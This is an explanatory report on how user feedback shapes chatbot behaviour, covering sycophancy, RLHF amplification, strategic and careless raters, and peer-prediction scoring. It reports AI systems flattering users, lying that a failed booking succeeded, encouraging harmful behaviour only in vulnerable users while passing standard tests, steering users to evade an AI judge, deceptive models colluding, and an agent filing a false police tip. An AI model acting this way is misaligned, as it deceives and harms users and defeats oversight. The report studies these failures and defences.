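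OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

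OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company had "changed how we use feedback" by August, but doesn't explain how or say whether clicks still served as a reward. It does say that OpenAI pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure covers a longer period but has a similar weakness. Allan Brooks, for example, kept coming back for about three weeks because of his delusion.

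### Liking an answer and judging it

An honest rating of satisfaction can still be a bad measure of quality. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unchanged. All four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the unchanged one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

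Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. Their satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and they also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The emails improved by about the same amount with either version.

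A developer that trained on these ratings would move away from the accurate version. It would have little reason to move towards extreme flattery, because people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. This may be because the ordinary version already agreed with users a lot. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the manner of the disagreement, and a more tactful assistant might be both accurate and popular. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a false answer to a true one.

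Many developers train a separate model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward instead of training on ratings directly. This doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or take over her decisions.

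### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences increases agreement with false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.) In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

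where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the model confirms it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters who see both kinds of answer choose the confirming one 55% of the time. The usual method of converting choices into rewards gives confirming answers an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If all confirming answers get the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, the results are:

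| Strength of training (β) | How often the model confirms the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

Raters were almost evenly split, but strong training turns their slight preference into the model's usual behaviour. Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so a few confirming answers with very high rewards can have the same effect under strong training, even if confirming answers do worse on average. The formula also shows that training can't make a model confirm the belief if it never did so before, because there are no confirming answers to make more likely.

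In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the rate at 30%. But the penalty will also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right unless the developer knows which users are mistaken, and the developer mostly lacks that ground truth.

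Recent evidence suggests that most sycophancy arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

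*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three large datasets of user preferences. People preferred the more validating of two answers slightly more often than the other, and the difference was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. But the results varied a lot by dataset. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the more validating answer had a 23-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It had a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset from recruited annotators in five countries.

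These findings weaken the claim that human feedback creates sycophancy, but they don't rule out the thumbs button as a cause. The three models in the first study learned from fixed, curated collections of preferences, whereas OpenAI added a signal from its own users. Chatbot Arena, the most similar to that signal of the three datasets in the second study, had by far the largest bias on those invalid claims. Both studies are also compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which training can only magnify behavior the model already shows some of the time.

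### Models that learn whom to mislead

Flattery is a mild way to win approval. In 2024, before the GPT-4o episode, an experiment showed how much further a model could go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

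| Situation | How the simulated users rated | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | They liked encouragement | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | They disliked hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | They rated later answers higher if they had tried it | To leave out the risks |
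| Asking about politics | They liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking case, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, so even an honest, careful user would have pressed thumbs-up.

In the first situation, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement and gave them background details that hinted at this. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. A developer watching average ratings would have seen an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, since their prompts didn't contain the details that triggered the behaviour. Reading real conversations would have worked better, because if 2% of them contain harmful encouragement, a random sample of 100 has an 87%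 chance of including at least one that does.

Two remedies did less than the researchers had hoped. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking case, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This was much harder for the AI judge to detect.

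The experiment provides limited evidence about real users because its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues describe the third situation as unrealistic, and they deliberately built settings in which harmful answers earned the best ratings. They did get similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

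Later findings support parts of this account. The GPT-4o update showed that a widely used product could drift towards winning approval, although it flattered users in general and didn't single out vulnerable ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models adjust how much they agree depending on who is asking. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. That study didn't train the models on users' ratings, so neither case shows a deployed model learning from ratings which users it can exploit.

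Training on user feedback can undermine the reporting mechanisms described earlier by changing honest readers' impressions of the model's answers. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum reward a reader for reporting her impression. If training has made wrong answers more convincing, honest readers will agree that those answers are fine, and both mechanisms will reward them for saying so.

### Ratings meant to steer the model

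People can also rate dishonestly to change what a model does. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers can plant false claims in a model that trains on those ratings.

Raters can have a reason to lie even if they aren't malicious. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies unpaid raters who want the finished model to suit them. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do.

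Existing methods don't have this property, as one of their examples shows. Suppose Ana cares only about short answers and Ben cares only about sources. Style A is fairly short and gives some sources, while style B is very short and gives none. The developer estimates how much each rater values each style and picks the one with the higher average:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's real value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
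| Ben's real value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Ana's value if she pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after Ana's false report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben both rate honestly, the developer picks style A. If Ana instead rates answers as though sources annoyed her, the developer picks style B, so she gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.50. In the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates like this can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

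A strategyproof method, one that gives raters nothing to gain by lying, can produce a much worse model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k raters can do k times worse than the best model for the group. With 100 raters, it might deliver 1% of the possible benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

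The *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* method assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, such as length and sourcing, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. It estimates each rater's weights from their choices, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

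Using the median discourages exaggeration. If five raters give sourcing weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the rater who gave 5 claims 100 instead, the mean jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. She can move the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which would lower it when she wants it higher.

Because the developer has to estimate the weights, the protection is approximate. Apart from logarithmic terms, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

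κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she judges, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave some of the possible models poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

However, the resulting model may suit the group less well. If three of five raters give a feature no weight and two give it a weight of 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0, so the method gives no weight to something that matters a lot to a minority. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on this loss shrinks as more raters join. But if raters continued to split three to two, the median would stay at 0 however many joined, so the result seems to require preferences spread fairly evenly around the average.

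A second part of the loss comes from errors in estimating the weights, and its bound grows with k/√n. Keeping that bound the same while going from one rater to 100 would therefore take 10,000 times as many comparisons per rater. That rules out ordinary users, who rarely rate anything, and would be difficult even for a paid panel. The guarantee also covers only one rater acting alone, so someone with enough accounts can still move a median. And if most raters sincerely enjoy flattery, a strategyproof method will produce a model that flatters them.

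### Finding careless raters with unequal answers

Careless feedback is probably a more common problem than strategic feedback. Weighting reporters by their record, as described earlier, requires staff to check some of their reports. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how careful a user is without checking any of her individual ratings.

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li would have the two answers come from different models, one known to be stronger. A careful user should usually prefer the stronger model's answer, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. If careful users prefer it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

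1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is 1 for a fully careful user and 0 for a random one. If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, her estimated attentiveness is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5.

Users' choices alone aren't enough to determine μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully careful if μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs. Their algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness, based on her choices and the range of attentiveness among all users, and updating that range from the individual estimates.

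They tested this by simulating 400 users who made 50 choices each. A reward model, which scores answers automatically, made the careful choices, and the careless ones were coin flips. Cai and Li then trained a model on everybody's choices or only on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In one set of tests they varied the gap between the two models that wrote the answers. The last three columns show how often the trained model beat its original version:

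| How often careful users prefer the first model | Trained on all users | Trained on the 80% who seemed most attentive | Selected using true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Selecting users helped only when the models differed. The size of the gap between them matters because 50 choices are a small sample. With μ at 0.74, the standard error of a user's estimated attentiveness is about 0.3, which is too large to judge an individual fairly. At 0.98 it falls to about 0.15. But a wide gap means giving users a much worse answer in every comparison, and Cai and Li note that very poor answers can also make training less effective.

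Real users would be harder to sort than simulated ones. Someone might have good reasons to prefer the weaker model, such as its being more frank or working better in her language, and the method would count her as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which could help with differences in language but not in taste. If the stronger model is also more flattering, users who enjoy flattery will look the most attentive, and selecting them would worsen the problem with GPT-4o's ratings. Like weighting by record, the method offers little protection against an attacker who chooses carefully in ordinary comparisons and lies only about the subject he wants to influence.

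## Written reports scored or produced by language models

A written complaint, such as "this gives an adult dose for a six-year-old", shows staff what to check, while a thumbs-down doesn't. But the scoring rules described so far can't score such comments. Correlated agreement counts how often each pair of answers occurs together. A form with three possible answers has only nine pairs, but two people almost never write the same sentence, so almost every pair of written comments would occur only once. The Bayesian truth serum would require each reader to estimate how many others would write each possible comment. A developer could first sort comments into a few categories, but this would discard the details that made them useful.

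### Scoring a report by how well it predicts another

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the original peer-prediction rule, which turns one reader's report into a forecast of another's. The rule requires the developer to know the relevant probabilities. Lu and colleagues get them from a language model, which can estimate how likely one piece of text is to follow another.

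Suppose Ana and Ben both review the chatbot's answer about the six-year-old. Ana's score is

log P(Ben's report | Ana's report) − log P(Ben's report)

The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule. The second is the forecast without Ana's report. She can't affect it, so subtracting it leaves her incentives unchanged, but it means that a score of zero indicates a report that didn't help. If Ben's report says that the dose is too high for a child, the scores might be:

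| Ana's report | Estimated chance of Ben's complaint | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 |
| "This is an adult dose, and the patient is six" | 40% | 3.0 |
| "This is a bad answer" | 3% | 0.4 |
| "This answer is politically biased" | 1% | −0.7 |

With an open model, the developer can read the probabilities of the successive words in Ben's report and multiply them. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. For those, Lu and colleagues have the model split Ben's report into separate judgments and rate how strongly Ana's report contradicts or supports each one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

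If the model's forecasts are accurate enough, a reader with an honest partner can gain only a little by lying. But that gain grows in proportion to the payment, so a developer who pays more per point to make careful reading worthwhile also increases what a reader could earn by exploiting the model's forecasting errors.

Reports can also predict each other for superficial reasons. Two reviews of a machine-learning paper will probably both mention "training", even if one reviewer read only the title. To address this, Lu and colleagues have a language model rewrite every review in a standard format, which removes differences in style. They also give the scoring model the paper's abstract, so that a review earns points only for what it adds to the abstract. For a chatbot, the developer could use a short summary of the conversation in place of the abstract, and a report that merely repeated the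 summary would earn almost nothing.

They tested the method on reviews of 1,000 restaurants and 300 research papers. Average scores fell when they swapped a review for one about something else, or deleted every other sentence. They then replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they expected to be less informative. The last column below assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, as they roughly did:

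| Method | Replacement | Average fall in score | How often the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 70% |
| Without the abstract | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 56% |
| With the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 74% |
| With the abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 64% |

Adding the abstract made the scores better at separating human reviews from GPT-4's, but a single score is still unreliable. Even then, it would take about 30 reviews for the average gap between the two to reach two standard errors. A developer could use these scores to compare regular panel members over time, but shouldn't dismiss one complaint because it scored badly. The test used models from 2023. A current model may well write a more informative review than a person in a hurry, and would then deserve the higher score.

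The abstract removes only the cues it contains, so this method still rewards readers who are all misled by the same alarming medical term, and it may still give no reward to a lone pharmacist who is right.

Lu and colleagues didn't study malicious reporters, who could probably score very well. Two accomplices who submit the same invented complaint make each other's reports easy to predict. Software can catch exact copies, but rewriting reports in a standard format would raise the accomplices' scores by making even reworded copies look alike.

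### Peer prediction among AI models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the same kind of score to find honest answers among those of several AI models. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one model's answer (the *target*) is with and without seeing another model's answer (the *source*). The source's score is the increase in the target's log probability. The procedure repeats for every pairing. The expert can be a tiny model that couldn't answer the question itself.

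The idea is that informative answers help predict less informative ones. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but a wrong answer is little help in predicting a right one.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The model regained most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring was about one sixtieth of its size. Rewards from a model that judged each answer directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

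Direct judging did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

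This advantage disappears with a stronger expert. In another experiment, the researchers measured how closely each score tracked whether an answer was correct. The models that wrote the answers had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
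| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but the pattern is clear. A developer with a trustworthy judge about as capable as the model should ask the judge. Peer prediction is for cases without such a judge, and even then the developer should test several experts on questions with known answers.

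The paper's first theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives higher rewards, if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. The second allows different beliefs, but it needs many participants and experts from the same population, and it shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium. Neither theorem covers collusion. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. The method worked better with a much smaller expert.

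These results are weak evidence of whether people would report honestly. Training changes a model directly in response to its reward, but a person may not understand her score or care about it. The models also had no incentive to save effort or harm a competitor. Their answers, including reasoning, were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, while a user's complaint may be a single sentence, which gives the expert much less information.

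The correlation between average scores and accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Complaints about flattery or bias probably have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that software can sometimes pick out the more truthful of several detailed texts without access to the ground truth.

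### AI writers and human raters

Language models can also write the reports. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose that both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them. They argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, so people could still trust notes drafted by AI.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of notes raters approved for display rose by 86% over the following year. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, but used only 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time by avoiding posts where a note seems unlikely to succeed and by deleting some unpromising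 notes after as few as three ratings.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a separate AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes, probably in part because the AI notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged a slightly higher quality score, 0.21 against 0.18.

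Both studies measure whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. Li and colleagues warn that AI writers could become very good at producing persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also propose training these models on predicted ratings from people with different viewpoints. That would discourage one-sided notes, but it could make the models even better at persuading people of false claims if raters on every side miss the same errors.

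A developer that accepts AI-written reports about its chatbot will need to limit their number. X shows people an AI writer's notes only after the writer's 50 most recent notes pass a set of checks, including that at least 95% of them have working links. It then sets a daily quota based on the writer's "hit rate", which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total number of recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

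A similar quota for AI reports would protect staff from having to read too many bad ones. But it would reward an AI reporter for reporting only failures that staff already recognise, when the developer most needs to hear about new ones. The developer could avoid this by reserving part of the quota for complaints that don't fit any existing cluster.

AI could also help people write their own reports. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature on X in which a language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. A reporting form could similarly turn "I think this dose is wrong" into a full report with the relevant passage and a source. This would help users who find it hard to explain a problem, as long as they check that the draft doesn't claim more than they know.

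### A tip from nobody

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about the case. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam. Nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October.

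Theories of honest reporting assume that a reporter has seen something and decides whether to tell the truth about it. In this case there was no observation to report, and no sign that anyone wanted to mislead the police. A payment for honesty would have made no difference, and it was screening that kept the tip from investigators.

An AI agent that comes across a chatbot company's complaint form could do the same thing. The company can require a link to the conversation and confirm that it took place, a check the police lacked. An outside charity can't check the company's logs, so it would have to contact reporters or ask them for a shared link. Confirming that a conversation took place doesn't prove that a person found anything wrong with it.

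### Many users, one model

Suppose a chatbot gives fifty users a correct drug dose, and they all ask a second AI assistant to check it. The assistant relies on outdated guidance and calls the dose dangerous. All fifty users file complaints, which the assistant words differently for each of them. The complaints come from real people who believe them, so counting each person once doesn't help. Duplicate detection may also fail because the wording varies. Peer prediction for text would even reward the complaints, since each one makes the others easier to predict.

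Fifty differently worded complaints can all rest on one mistake if every copy of the assistant has learned the same outdated guidance. Conversely, if users ask a chatbot to check its own answer and it repeats the error, none of them will report it.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

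Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers are wrong together:

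p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the running example, both error rates are 10%, so the result is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Gorbett and colleagues estimated correlations from models' internal activity as the models assessed true and false claims. With one method, the average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the same correlation applies to harmful and harmless outputs, two flags are worth:

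| Correlation between errors | Share of twice-flagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent readers) | 81% |
| 0.26 | 57% |
| 0.36 | 51% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 32% |

The fifty users are close to the bottom row, where a second flag adds nothing to the first.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without ground truth. The developer asks two models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, as the assistant with outdated guidance would.

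A reporting form should ask users what they noticed themselves and whether an AI helped them judge the answer they are reporting. Some users won't disclose AI help, so the form should also ask for evidence that didn't come from a chatbot. If fifty complaints about a recommended dose cite only an AI assistant's opinion, they should count as one complaint until somebody checks the dose against the medicine's label.
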